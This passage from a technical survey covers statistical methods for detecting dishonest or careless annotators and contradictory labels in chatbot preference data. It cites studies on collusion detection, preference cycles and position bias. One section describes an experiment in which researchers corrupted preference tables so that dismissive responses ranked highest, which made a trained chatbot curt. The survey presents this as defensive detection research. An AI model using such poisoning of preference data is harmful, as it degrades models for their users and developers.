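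A good fit also doesn't prove that the estimated accuracies are right. Suppose half the comparisons are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other half are so hard that everyone guesses. Each annotator has an accuracy of 0.75, but every pair of annotators has c = 0.5, so the table fits a rank-one model perfectly. The formula gives everyone a skill of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and an accuracy of about 0.85.

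### Separating the dishonest annotators

In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) extended the approach to any number of label classes. They assume that honest annotators follow the Dawid–Skene model, each with a full confusion matrix, while dishonest ones may collude in any way. Their method has five steps.

The first is to compute the agreement rate for every pair of annotators who share comparisons. For two honest annotators *j* and *m*, the expected rate is

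agreement = Σ_t π_t × Σ_k C_j(t, k) × C_m(t, k),

where π_t and C_j are the class priors and confusion matrices of the Dawid–Skene model. With K classes, each annotator contributes K² numbers to this sum, so apart from its diagonal the honest part of the table has rank at most K². That is four for a choice between A and B, and nine when annotators can also declare a tie. An honest annotator's agreement with dishonest colleagues obeys the same limit, as long as the dishonest ones decide on their answers without seeing the honest ones. Agreement among the dishonest annotators has no such limit. The method needs more than K² honest annotators, so at least ten if ties are allowed.

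The second step cleans the table with robust principal component analysis. This technique splits a table into a low-rank part *L* and a part *S* in which most entries are zero. Among all pairs that add up to the observed table, it picks the one that minimises

(sum of the singular values of L) + λ × (sum of the absolute entries of S).

Each singular value measures the strength of one factor in *L*, so the first term favours solutions with few factors. The second term favours few exceptions, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. *S* holds the diagonal of the agreement matrix and accidental links between individual pairs of labellers. The procedure also works when some pairs never labelled the same comparison.

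In the third step, the checker tries to write each annotator's column of *L* as a combination of a few other columns. Honest annotators' columns all lie in the same low-dimensional space, so they mostly reproduce one another. The checker links annotators whose columns help reproduce each other and splits the resulting network into two clusters.

The table doesn't show which cluster is honest, so the fourth step uses outside information. The checker can assume that most annotators are honest and choose the larger cluster, or choose the cluster that contains someone they know is trustworthy. The second option can work even if most annotators are dishonest. A developer could create a trusted annotator by having an employee label some of the comparisons, but the employee would have to read the content.

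The last step keeps some of the information in the suspect labels. It merges them into the labels of a single imaginary annotator, then runs Dawid–Skene on that annotator and the honest cluster together.

Traganitis and Giannakis first tested the method on synthetic data with 60 annotators, three classes and 5,000 items. Each annotator labelled a random fifth of the items, so two annotators typically had about 200 items in common. The dishonest annotators all gave the same wrong label on a chosen set of items. On the other items, one type of dishonest annotator always gave the right label, and another made independent mistakes, as an honest annotator would.

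The method identified the first type of annotator almost perfectly, regardless of their share of the annotators or items, while the accuracy of ordinary Dawid–Skene fell quickly towards 50% as their number grew. But these annotators were easy to detect because they gave identical labels on every item they shared, right or wrong. A checker could have caught them by looking for pairs with 100% agreement.

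The second type is a better test. With 30% of the annotators dishonest, the method worked well when they falsified many items, but when they falsified few, it put all 60 annotators into one cluster and identified none of the dishonest ones. It also misclassified some annotators when about 20% were dishonest, although the final labels were still accurate.

Rare falsification is hard to find. Two independent annotators with an accuracy of 0.75 agree on 62.5% of two-option comparisons. If they conspire to give the same label on 2% of comparisons and work honestly on the others, their agreement rises to 63.3%. With 200 shared comparisons, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so the increase is too small to detect for any one pair. Yet that 2% might include every comparison that involves a particular company's products.

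The tests on real data used six sets of crowdsourced labels:

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Classes | Labels per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 2 | 108 |
| RTE (sentence implication) | 800 | 164 | 2 | 49 |
| Sentence polarity | 5,000 | 203 | 2 | 137 |
| Dog | 807 | 109 | 5 | 74 |
| Web | 2,665 | 177 | 5 | 88 |
| Adult2 | 333 | 269 | 4 | 12 |

The honest annotators were real people, but the dishonest ones were simulated and gave false labels to 90% or 50% of the items. Traganitis and Giannakis had also removed anyone who gave the same answer every time. With one trusted annotator, their method usually gave more accurate final labels than voting, Dawid–Skene and two matrix-completion methods. The version that assumes an honest majority did about as well until half the annotators were dishonest. Accuracy dipped on some datasets when only 10% of annotators were dishonest,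 which Traganitis and Giannakis attribute to the difficulty of finding a small cluster beside a large one. Developers with a few bad annotators among many good ones would be in that situation.

### Discarding extreme estimates

*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) uses a simpler model in which each annotator has one accuracy. Its method uses each colleague to make a separate estimate of an annotator's skill, throws away the highest and lowest estimates, and averages the rest. It repeats this for every annotator until the averages stop changing.

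The earlier table shows how this helps. Given the true skills of the other three, the estimate of annotator 3's skill is 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.3 from annotator 1 and 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.3 from annotator 2. The estimate from annotator 4, who shares errors with annotator 3, is 0.60 / 0.5 = 1.2, which is impossible. Dropping the extremes removes that estimate. In practice the other skills are also unknown, and four annotators are too few to estimate them.

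Ma and Olshevsky proved exactly when the method succeeds. Their proof treats the usable cells of the agreement matrix as links in a network and assumes that at most F of the links from any point lead to corrupted annotators. The method then recovers the skills of all the honest annotators if and only if, for any two non-overlapping groups of points, at least one group contains a point with 2F + 1 or more links leading out of that group. A developer can meet this condition by assigning comparisons at random and giving annotators many colleagues in common. The share of dishonest annotators that the method can tolerate shrinks as the crowd grows, but so slowly that it is still about 16% for ten billion people.

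In experiments on 17 real datasets, Ma and Olshevsky replaced randomly chosen workers with simulated adversaries. Their method made the fewest errors on 16 of the datasets, and on several large ones it still worked when nearly half the workers were corrupt. It did badly on the remaining dataset, where the ordinary workers already seemed unreliable. It also wasn't always the best method when there were no adversaries, so a developer with honest but unskilled annotators might do better with plain Dawid–Skene.

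A checker can also look for corrupted annotators in the label matrix. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *Matrix completion with column manipulation*, studied tables in which most columns follow a low-rank pattern and a few can contain anything. They proved that the tolerable share of corrupted columns is at most the share of filled cells divided by the rank, up to a constant. MultiPref has labels in fewer than 2% of its cells, so even with a rank of one, the limit would be around 2% of annotators, or four or five people, up to that constant. The approach also suits crowdsourcing only if honest annotators nearly always give the right answer, because independent mistakes destroy the low-rank pattern. As Chen and colleagues point out, a column that doesn't fit may belong to an honest person with unusual preferences.

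### Comparing responses instead of annotators

The same mathematics also applies to a table with a row and a column for each response to a prompt. Each cell gives the probability P_ij that annotators prefer response *i* to response *j*. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) uses this table to look for corrupted comparisons. Unlike the agreement matrix, the table doesn't require annotator identifiers.

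Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds in each cell is a difference between two rewards:

log(P_ij / (1 − P_ij)) = r_i − r_j.

The table of log-odds has rank two because each entry is the row's reward minus the column's reward. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Both log-odds are about 1, so the log-odds of A over C should be about 2, which means annotators should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 27% of the time, at least one of the three cells is wrong. With more responses, each cell belongs to many such triples, so the checker can locate the error.

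Nguyen and colleagues fill in missing cells, use robust principal component analysis to separate a rank-two table from a sparse table of corruptions, and rank the responses by the cleaned table. The method assumes that each response has only a few corrupted comparisons. A campaign that boosts one response against all its rivals violates this assumption. If the campaign raises all of that response's log-odds by the same amount, the table still has rank two, and the response appears better than it is.

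The proof that the method works assumes far more data than anyone collects. For the Bradley–Terry model, it allows fewer than n / 1,024 corrupted comparisons per response, where *n* is the number of responses to a prompt, and the limit is lower if the rewards are unevenly spread. A prompt therefore needs more than 1,024 responses before the proof allows any corruption. The proof also requires many thousands of labels for each pair.

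The experiments used much smaller tables, and the method did better than the theorem guarantees. For one prompt asking for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, Nguyen and colleagues collected 15 responses and had GPT-4 Turbo rank them. They turned the ranking into rewards, computed the 105 pairwise probabilities, and then deleted or altered some at random. The method restored the table without error when about 40% of the comparisons were missing, or when 10% were corrupt. With 10% missing and another 10% corrupt, the error was about 1%. After they added 15 imaginary responses that lose to all the real ones, the method could tolerate 70% missing or 40% corrupt.

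These conditions are unusually favourable because the uncorrupted cells hold exact probabilities, constructed to follow the Bradley–Terry model. With real data, each probability has to be estimated from a handful of votes. If four annotators all prefer A to B, the estimated probability is 100% and its log-odds are infinite, so a developer would have to adjust the estimate before fitting. Real preferences may also depart from the model even without corruption.

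A second experiment tested the effect on a chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues took up to 34 responses to each of 80 prompts, with ratings from GPT-4 standing in for human judgements, because they knew of no public dataset in which several people compared many responses to the same prompt. They added five dismissive responses to each prompt, such as a refusal to spend time on the question, and altered the table so that these rose to the top. All 80 tables then had a rank well above two, which exposed the tampering. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small chatbot with Direct Preference Optimization on each version of the data and measured it on AlpacaEval 2:

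| Training data | Length-corrected win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.20% | 1,725 |
| Corrupted | 0.00% | 170 |
| Recovered | 10.84% | 1,718 |

Training on the corrupted data made the chatbot curt and unhelpful, and training on the recovered data prevented this. But a perfect recovery would only restore the original data, so the extra 2.6 points probably come from the random choice of training pairs or from differences between training runs. The attack was also crude enough that anyone who read the injected responses would have spotted them at once.

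Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may filter out the preferences of minority groups. They suggest reviewing the entries it changes, which would make the label-only check a way to choose what to read.

### Tests on preference data

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) tested the method of Parisi and colleagues on preference labels, but with simulated annotators and robots instead of chatbots. Crowds of 7, 11 and 15 annotators compared short clips of a walking robot, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote beat the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. The gain was largest when the members differed most in accuracy. Robots trained on the weighted labels also performed better.

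Chhan and colleagues then simulated a disagreement about goals. Eleven people wanted a robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the two groups, with a boundary near zero. In a crowd of 150, automatically clustering the weights identified the minority of 40, and the labels inferred for each group were at least 99% correct. Once further training let the robot run and jump at the same time, the groups stopped disagreeing and the separation vanished. The minority was sincere, but to a checker it would look much like a cartel. The method also required every person to label every pair of clips, and no large chatbot dataset is labeled that way.

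*CARE* (2026) extends the approach to AI judges. It splits a table derived from the judges' scores into a low-rank part and a sparse part. The low-rank part captures hidden influences on many judges, including the true quality of a response and any biases the judges share. The sparse part captures direct links between particular judges. The method needs a rule of thumb to decide which hidden factor is quality, much as Traganitis and Giannakis need an outside fact to decide which cluster is honest.

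*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models annotators and responses together. Each response *i* has a reward r_i, each annotator *a* has a competence β_a between −1 and 1, and the log-odds that *a* prefers response *i* to response *j* are β_a × (r_i − r_j). A competence of 0 means random clicking, and −1 means systematic reversal. The table of competence times reward, with a row for each annotator and a column for each response, has rank one.

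They tested the model on human comparisons with known answers. In one dataset, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older, and in the other, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. The figures are the percentage of item pairs that each method put in the right order:

| Method | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all annotators equal | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Shejole and colleagues | 79.21% | 69.59% |
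| CrowdBT, an earlier model with annotator reliability | 79.17% | 70.02% |

Estimating annotators' competence made almost no difference on the face data, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed people who failed easy test questions. It helped a little more on passages, where the older CrowdBT model did best. The benefit became clear only when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data. As spammers rose to 44% of all annotators, the plain Bradley–Terry ranking got much worse, while rankings from models that estimated each annotator's competence declined far less.

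Face comparisons also suit this model better than chatbot feedback does. Each face appeared in about 55 comparisons on average, and any face can be compared with any other. Chatbot responses are compared only with responses to the same prompt, and most prompts in MultiPref have only a few comparisons. Shejole and colleagues leave chatbot training to future work, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested either kind of low-rank fit on human preference labels for a language model.

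## What do contradictory rankings reveal?

One annotator's labels can form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If the responses have a true order, at least one of those labels is wrong. Unlike agreement rates and agreement matrices, this check doesn't need labels from a second annotator.

### How often chance produces a cycle

Suppose an annotator compares all three pairs among three responses to a prompt. The three choices have eight possible outcomes. Six match a ranking, and the other two are cycles (A over B over C over A, and the reverse). An annotator who clicks at random therefore produces a cycle in a quarter of such triads, on average.

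Better annotators produce fewer cycles, but the rate falls slowly. If the true order is A, B, C and the annotator judges each pair correctly with probability *p*, one of the cycles takes two right answers and a wrong one, and the other takes one right answer and two wrong ones:

P(cycle) = p² × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p)² = p × (1 − p).

The formula gives a cycle rate of 25% for someone who clicks at random, 24% for an annotator with an accuracy of 0.6, 19% for 0.75 and 9% for 0.9. The annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 makes at least one mistake in 27% of triads, so two thirds of the triads that contain a mistake look consistent. For instance, if the correct order is A, B, C, swapping A and B produces the consistent ranking B, A, C. The formula also gives the same rate for an accuracy of 0.1 as for 0.9. An annotator who always picks the longer response never produces a cycle, so neither a check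 nor a payment rule based on transitivity would catch them.

For more than three responses, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out how to count cycles from the number of wins alone. If an annotator has compared every pair among *n* responses, and response *i* won w_i times, the number of circular triads is

d = n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6 − Σ_i w_i(w_i − 1) / 2.

The first term is the number of triads. In a consistent triad, exactly one response beats the other two, and a response with w_i wins does this in w_i(w_i − 1) / 2 triads, so the sum counts the consistent ones. Longer cycles need no separate count, because when every pair has a label, any longer cycle comes with a cycle of three. Kendall's coefficient of consistency then compares *d* with its largest possible value:

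ζ = 1 − d / d_max, where d_max is (n³ − n) / 24 for odd *n* and (n³ − 4n) / 24 for even *n*.

Suppose five responses win 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. There are ten triads, and the sum is 6 + 3 = 9, which leaves one circular triad, made up of the three responses with one win each. Five responses can form at most five circular triads, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

A score of 0.8 on five responses is weak evidence of a careful annotator. The ten comparisons can come out in 1,024 ways, of which 120 contain no circular triad and another 120 contain exactly one. Random clicking therefore scores 0.8 or better 23% of the time and a perfect 1 12% of the time. With six responses, the chance of a perfect score falls to 2%, but each prompt requires 15 comparisons. A checker can also combine an annotator's results over many prompts. A random clicker gets through 11 separate triads without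 a cycle only 4% of the time. Telling a random clicker from a mediocre annotator takes much more data, since cycle rates of 25% and 19% differ by two standard errors only after nearly 200 triads, or nearly 600 comparisons.

### Splitting labels into a ranking part and a cyclic part

Kendall's count requires a label for every pair, and it treats a slight preference like a strong one. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, developed a method that also handles missing pairs, graded preferences and labels from many people. It turns the preference for response *i* over response *j* into a number Y_ij, which is negative if people prefer *j*. For a single choice this can be +1 or −1, and for several annotators it can be their average. The method then looks for scores *s* that minimise

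Σ w_ij × (s_i − s_j − Y_ij)²,

where w_ij is the number of people who compared the pair. The fitted differences s_i − s_j are the ranking part of the data, and whatever they leave over is the cyclic part. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the data. Mathematicians call this a Hodge decomposition. It needs only ordinary least squares, whereas finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels is a problem with no known fast solution for large sets.

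The table applies the method to one annotator who ranks A, B, and C consistently and to another whose choices form a cycle. A negative number in the last row means A beats C.

| | Consistent: label | Ranking part | Cyclic part | Cycle: label | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| B over C | +1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | −4/3 | 1/3 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

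For the cyclic annotator, the best scores are all zero, and the cyclic part accounts for all of the labels. The consistent annotator gets scores of 2/3, 0 and −2/3 but still has a cyclic part, whose squared size is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, or one ninth of the total of 3. This part remains because if A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, A should lead C by two, but a binary label can only record a lead of one.

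With binary labels, even a perfectly consistent ranking can have a cyclic part above zero, so a nonzero cyclic part does not by itself show contradiction. The cyclic share of a perfectly consistent ranking grows with the number of responses, from 20% for five responses to nearly a third for long rankings. If every pair has one binary label, the cyclic share gives the same information as Kendall's count of circular triads. With five responses, each circular triad adds 16 percentage points to the 20% for a consistent ranking.

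When some comparisons are missing, the decomposition can detect contradictions that a count of triads would miss. Four responses might form a ring in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while nobody has compared A with C or B with D. No three of them have labels for all their pairs, so there is no complete triad to count. Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part into loops of three and longer loops like this one. If nearly all of it comes from loops of three, they suggest trusting the ranking's broad order but not the order of neighbours. In their example, a crowd of gourmets can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first.

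### Locating the labels responsible

A single cycle of three responses is not enough to identify the wrong label, because the cyclic part is the same size on all three labels. Comparing more responses helps. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and an annotator labels five of the six pairs correctly but puts D above A. Least squares then gives A and B the same score, and C and D the same lower score. The table shows how much of each label the scores do not explain, and how many circular triads contain it.

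| Label | Unexplained amount | Circular triads |
|---|---|---|
| D over A (wrong) | 1.5 | 2 |
| A over B | 1.0 | 1 |
| C over D | 1.0 | 1 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 1 |
| B over D | 0.5 | 1 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0 |

The wrong label stands out on both measures, but it has also distorted the scores. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, addressed this by giving each label its own possible correction γ and minimising

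½ × Σ (s_i − s_j + γ − Y)² + λ × Σ |γ|,

with one term for each label. The scores can absorb any ranking part, so corrections are useful only for explaining the cyclic part. The penalty λ makes most of them exactly zero. The procedure therefore looks for a small set of labels whose errors would account for most of the cyclic part, which Xu and colleagues call a sparse approximation of it. With λ = 1, only the label for D over A gets a correction in the example above. The scores become 0.5, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.5, which restores the true order. A checker who doesn't know the right λ can start high and lower it gradually. Labels then acquire corrections one after another, roughly from the most suspicious to the least.

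Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated comparisons among 16 items, reversing a random share of the labels. They measured how often a reversed label ranked as more suspicious than a correct one, where 50% is chance. With 1,000 comparisons, or about eight per pair, the figure was 99.9% when 5% of labels were wrong, 98% when 30% were wrong and 90% when 40% were wrong. It fell to chance when half were wrong, because the labels then contain no information about the order. Chatbot data has far fewer comparisons among responses to the same prompt.

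The simulated errors were also random. Xu and colleagues had no answer key for real data, but they could partially test the method in one case. Of 11 internet volunteers who compared two distorted copies of a photograph, seven preferred copy 10 and four preferred copy 2. After dropping the most suspicious 5% of all labels for that photograph's copies, the method ranked copy 2 higher. Xu and colleagues then asked 20 more people to judge the pair carefully in a laboratory, and 80% preferred copy 2. The comparisons with other copies were evidently more informative than the 11 direct votes. The seven volunteers may not have been careless, though. Copy 2 was blurred and copy 10 had blocky patches in the background, so Xu and colleagues think the choice depended on whether a person looked at the foreground or the whole picture.

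The same paper applies the method to sports results. Among 1,230 basketball games from the 2010–11 NBA season, the 13 most suspicious included the Milwaukee Bucks' 98–79 win over the much stronger Los Angeles Lakers. In tennis, the method picked out Nikolay Davydenko's win over Rafael Nadal. Both upsets were recorded correctly. The method finds labels that a single ranking cannot explain, and a checker needs other evidence to call them mistakes.

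### How often labels contradict one another

The best evidence on people comes from research on search engines. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) asked crowdworkers which of two web pages was more relevant to a query. They used 12 queries with 12 pages each, collected at least three judgements per pair and merged them by vote. Workers had to pick a page in one version of the task and could also declare a tie in the other.

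| Type of triad | Share that was transitive |
|---|---|
| Ties not allowed | 96% |
| Ties allowed, all triads | 75% |
| – no ties in the triad | 98% |
| – one tie | 90% |
| – two or three ties | 32% |

Hui and Berberich conclude that transitivity holds for forced choices but not in general when workers can declare ties. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, points out that random choices are transitive 75% of the time without ties but only 48% of the time with them, because just 13 of the 27 possible outcomes are transitive. Correcting for chance with the kappa formula gives 0.84 for forced choices and 0.52 with ties, so chance explains only part of the gap.

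Another part probably comes from how people use ties. Suppose A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C. A careful annotator may call each pair a tie and still notice that A is better than C. The study counts this as a violation, even though all three labels are sensible. When annotators can declare ties, as in MultiPref, a checker would do better to count only cycles made entirely of definite preferences.

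The 96% measures the consistency of different workers' combined votes, not of individual workers. Each worker did a small part of the job, so different people usually judged the three pairs in a triad, and voting had already removed some of the mistakes. Workers also had to maintain at least 70% accuracy on test questions. Hui and Berberich cite an earlier study in which six trained judges each judged whole triads, and 99% of the triads were transitive.

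For chatbot answers, the published rates describe AI judges. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, and tested three AI judges for accuracy and consistency:

| Judge | Agreement with human preferences | Transitivity violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 68.4% | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 68.3% | 15.3% |

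Gemini's violation rate is three times GPT-4o's, but their accuracy differs by only about one point, so a low violation rate is a poor guide to whether a judge agrees with people. The rates also depend on which triads are counted. Jahan and colleagues treat a triad as untestable if one response has already beaten both others, since the remaining label can't create a cycle. Leaving out these triads raises the violation rate expected from random choices to above 25%, so the paper's figures are not comparable with rates calculated over all triads.

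The human labels in LFQA-HP-1M can't fill the gap. Most of them come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer is the one with the higher score. Scores always put answers in a consistent order, so these labels could not contain a cycle even if individual voters were inconsistent.

### Using cycles to clean the data

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Voting with the Graph* that a label in many cycles is more likely to be wrong. They assume that the *n* responses have a true order and that each label is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the label between two responses is wrong, any response that lies between them in the true order completes a cycle when its labels with both are right, which has probability p². A correct label joins a cycle only if at least one of the other two labels is wrong, so the probability for each third response is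 at most p(1 − p). For two responses at opposite ends of a long ranking, a wrong label should therefore appear in at least p / (1 − p) times as many cycles as a correct one, or four times as many when *p* is 0.8.

Cycle counts detect large errors much better than small ones. With eight responses and *p* = 0.8, a wrong label between the best and the worst response appears in 3.84 cycles on average, and a correct one in 0.24. When two responses are neighbours in the true order, no response lies between them, so the expected number is 0.96 whether the label is right or wrong. Cycle counts therefore cannot reveal mistakes between neighbours, which are the pairs that annotators find hardest to judge.

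Liu and colleagues build a ranking instead of counting cycles. They move responses without losses to the front and responses without wins to the back, then choose among the rest by wins minus losses. They drop every label that contradicts the ranking. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses and values of *p* from 0.7 to 0.9, 85% of the dropped labels were errors, compared with 20% of all labels. The figure was 76% with 8 responses and 92% with 12. These percentages cover only the dropped labels, so they don't show how many errors remained. The simulations also assumed a true order, so every cycle resulted from error.

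The training experiments used an AI judge, Qwen3-32B, in place of human annotators. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and handled the contradictions in different ways. These are the win rates on version 2.0 of Arena-Hard, averaged over five runs:

| Treatment of contradictory labels | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Keep them all | 51.6% |
| Resolve them at random | 51.6% |
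| Reverse the suspicious labels | 51.0% |
| Scores from the Hodge decomposition | 52.5% |
| Drop the suspicious labels | 52.9% |

The standard deviation between runs was about one point, so the gain from dropping labels is barely larger than the noise, and the lead over the Hodge decomposition is within it. Reversing labels performed poorly, which supports a cautious policy, since reversing a correct label adds a new error.

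There were few cycles to remove. Across several leading AI judges from 2025, between 5% and 8% of prompts with four responses contained a cycle, whereas random choices without ties would produce one in 62.5% of prompts. Liu and colleagues also tried different instructions for the same judge, and choosing the wording by cycle rate alone would have selected the least accurate one. The wording with the fewest cycles (2.3% of prompts) had an accuracy of 76.8%, while the wording with the most (6.7%) reached 85.7%. The wording with the fewest cycles led the judge to declare more ties, which can't contribute to a cycle under their definition.

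### Honest cycles

The step from cycle to error assumes that a true order exists. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a group can lack one even if all its members are consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C |
| Annotator 2 | B | C | A |
| Annotator 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each annotator's own preferences are fully consistent (a Kendall coefficient of 1). If three people ranked the three options at random, their majority preferences would form a cycle about once in 18 times.

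A checker can recognise this case by testing each person's labels separately, if it has identifiers and complete records. Chatbot datasets rarely allow that, because different people usually label different pairs. Annotator 1 might compare only A with B, annotator 2 only B with C, and annotator 3 only C with A. Their three labels can form a cycle even though all of them are sincere, and nobody has labelled enough pairs to show that their own preferences are consistent. Dropping any one of the labels would discard one person's sincere preference and leave a ranking that the other two don't both hold.

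A single annotator can also produce this cycle. If the three rankings in the table came from three criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, instead of three annotators, someone who always picks the response that wins on two of the three would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time. Jiang and colleagues make the same point, and warn that cycles may be a property of the data rather than noise in it.

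Amidei proposes transitivity as a test of whether annotators are consistent with themselves, partly because it doesn't require showing them the same items twice. But he limits the proposal to tasks with one fixed criterion. Otherwise, someone might judge two pairs of sentences by grammar and the last pair by fluency. A vague criterion such as overall quality makes this more likely, and most chatbot feedback uses vague criteria. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may remove valid preferences when cycles are genuine.

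Repeating the same three comparisons could separate some of these cases. Someone who weighs several criteria in a fixed way should produce the same cycle again, while someone clicking at random would repeat all three choices only one time in eight.

### Models that represent cycles

Instead of deleting cycles, a developer can train a model that is able to represent them. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single reward with a list of coordinates. In the simplest version, each response is a point (x, y), and the log-odds that people prefer response *i* to response *j* are

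x_i × y_j − y_i × x_j.

If every *y* equals 1, this becomes x_i − x_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model. But if A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are all 0.87, so the model predicts 70% for each. With more coordinates, it can reproduce any pattern of preferences between pairs. A language model computes the coordinates from the prompt and the response, so this general preference model is content-aware. It is an alternative to cleaning the labels and does not find bad ones.

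To test it, the researchers constructed cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They compared each pair of responses on a different quality, so that A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The general model predicted 100% of the labels on four such datasets, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. No ranking can match more than two of the three labels in a cycle, so the upper end of that range is close to the 67% limit. The result confirms that the model can learn cycles, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences contain them, because the researchers constructed these cycles themselves.

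On RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two responses, the general model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Chatbots trained with the general model had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 than those trained with the Bradley–Terry model, but they also wrote longer answers. After correction for length, they did worse in 10 of 12 comparisons.

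Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a weakness in the general model. In the two-coordinate version, a response beats only those that lie less than half a turn ahead of it on the circle. Three responses in a cycle go all the way round, so no fourth response can beat all of them, even if it is plainly the best. More coordinates ease the problem, but for any fixed number there is still some cycle that no response can dominate. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward difference to the cyclic term, much like the ranking part and cyclic part of the Hodge decomposition. These are the average scores on RewardBench 2, a harder test, with the better of two versions shown for the general and hybrid models:

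| Language model | Bradley–Terry | General model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The general model's advantage has almost disappeared, and the hybrid's is around one point. Most questions in this benchmark have one correct response and three incorrect ones, which a single reward can represent. The gains therefore probably come from extra flexibility during training rather than from cycles in people's preferences.

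### The missing triangles

None of these studies measured how often individual people contradict themselves when they compare chatbot responses, and most existing datasets can't be used to measure it. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, so it contains no triangles to test. MultiPref averages about two comparisons per prompt, and a triangle needs three.

A developer could collect suitable data by generating three responses to each prompt and having the same person label all three pairs. MultiPref annotators gave 184 labels each on average, enough for 61 triads. Across 61 triads, a random clicker would produce about 15 cycles, an annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 about 5, and one with an accuracy of 0.75 about 11. Since the random clicker's count would typically vary by three or four, the test could distinguish the random clicker from the annotator with 0.9 accuracy, but not reliably from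 the one with 0.75.

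## What can be learned when each comparison has only one label?

Ordinary chatbot users mostly label comparisons that nobody else will see. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two responses to their own question and asks which is better. An agreement matrix needs a second person's label on the same comparison, and a preference cycle needs at least three responses, so neither can be used here. A checker can still learn something from each person's record if the developer knows which side each response appeared on, whether the person has seen the pair before, or which model wrote each response.

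A small share of careless votes can distort a ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, and replaced some with random votes. When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models they tracked moved five places in the ranking. They point out that a careless vote often looks like a sincere choice between two similar responses. Careless users may be easier to detect, because one user's votes together can imply an odd ranking of the models.

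### Position habits

When software shuffles the two responses, a person who ignores position should choose the left one about half the time. The standard error of that share is 0.5 / √n after *n* labels, or five percentage points after 100, so someone who chose left 65 times in 100 is three standard errors from an even split. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people as a group chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time, as expected, while an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60% of the time. The human average could still hide individual habits, because people who favour the left would cancel out people who favour the right.

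Testing many annotators also produces many false flags. A checker who flags everyone more than two standard errors from an even split will flag about 5% of fair annotators. If only 20 people in a crowd of 1,000 have a real habit of favoring one side, about 49 fair annotators will be flagged along with at most 20 biased ones, so most of the flags will be wrong. False-discovery control limits the expected share of flagged people who are fair.

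Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, built such a test for comparisons. Their model of a label is

Y = θ_i − θ_j + γ_a + noise,

where Y is +1 if annotator *a* chooses the left-hand item *i* and −1 for the right-hand item *j*. Each θ is an item's score, and γ_a is the annotator's position habit, which the model assumes to be zero for most people. The test has three steps:

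1. The checker gives each annotator a decoy, an artificial variable that has the same statistical relationships as the annotator's real one but no effect on the labels.
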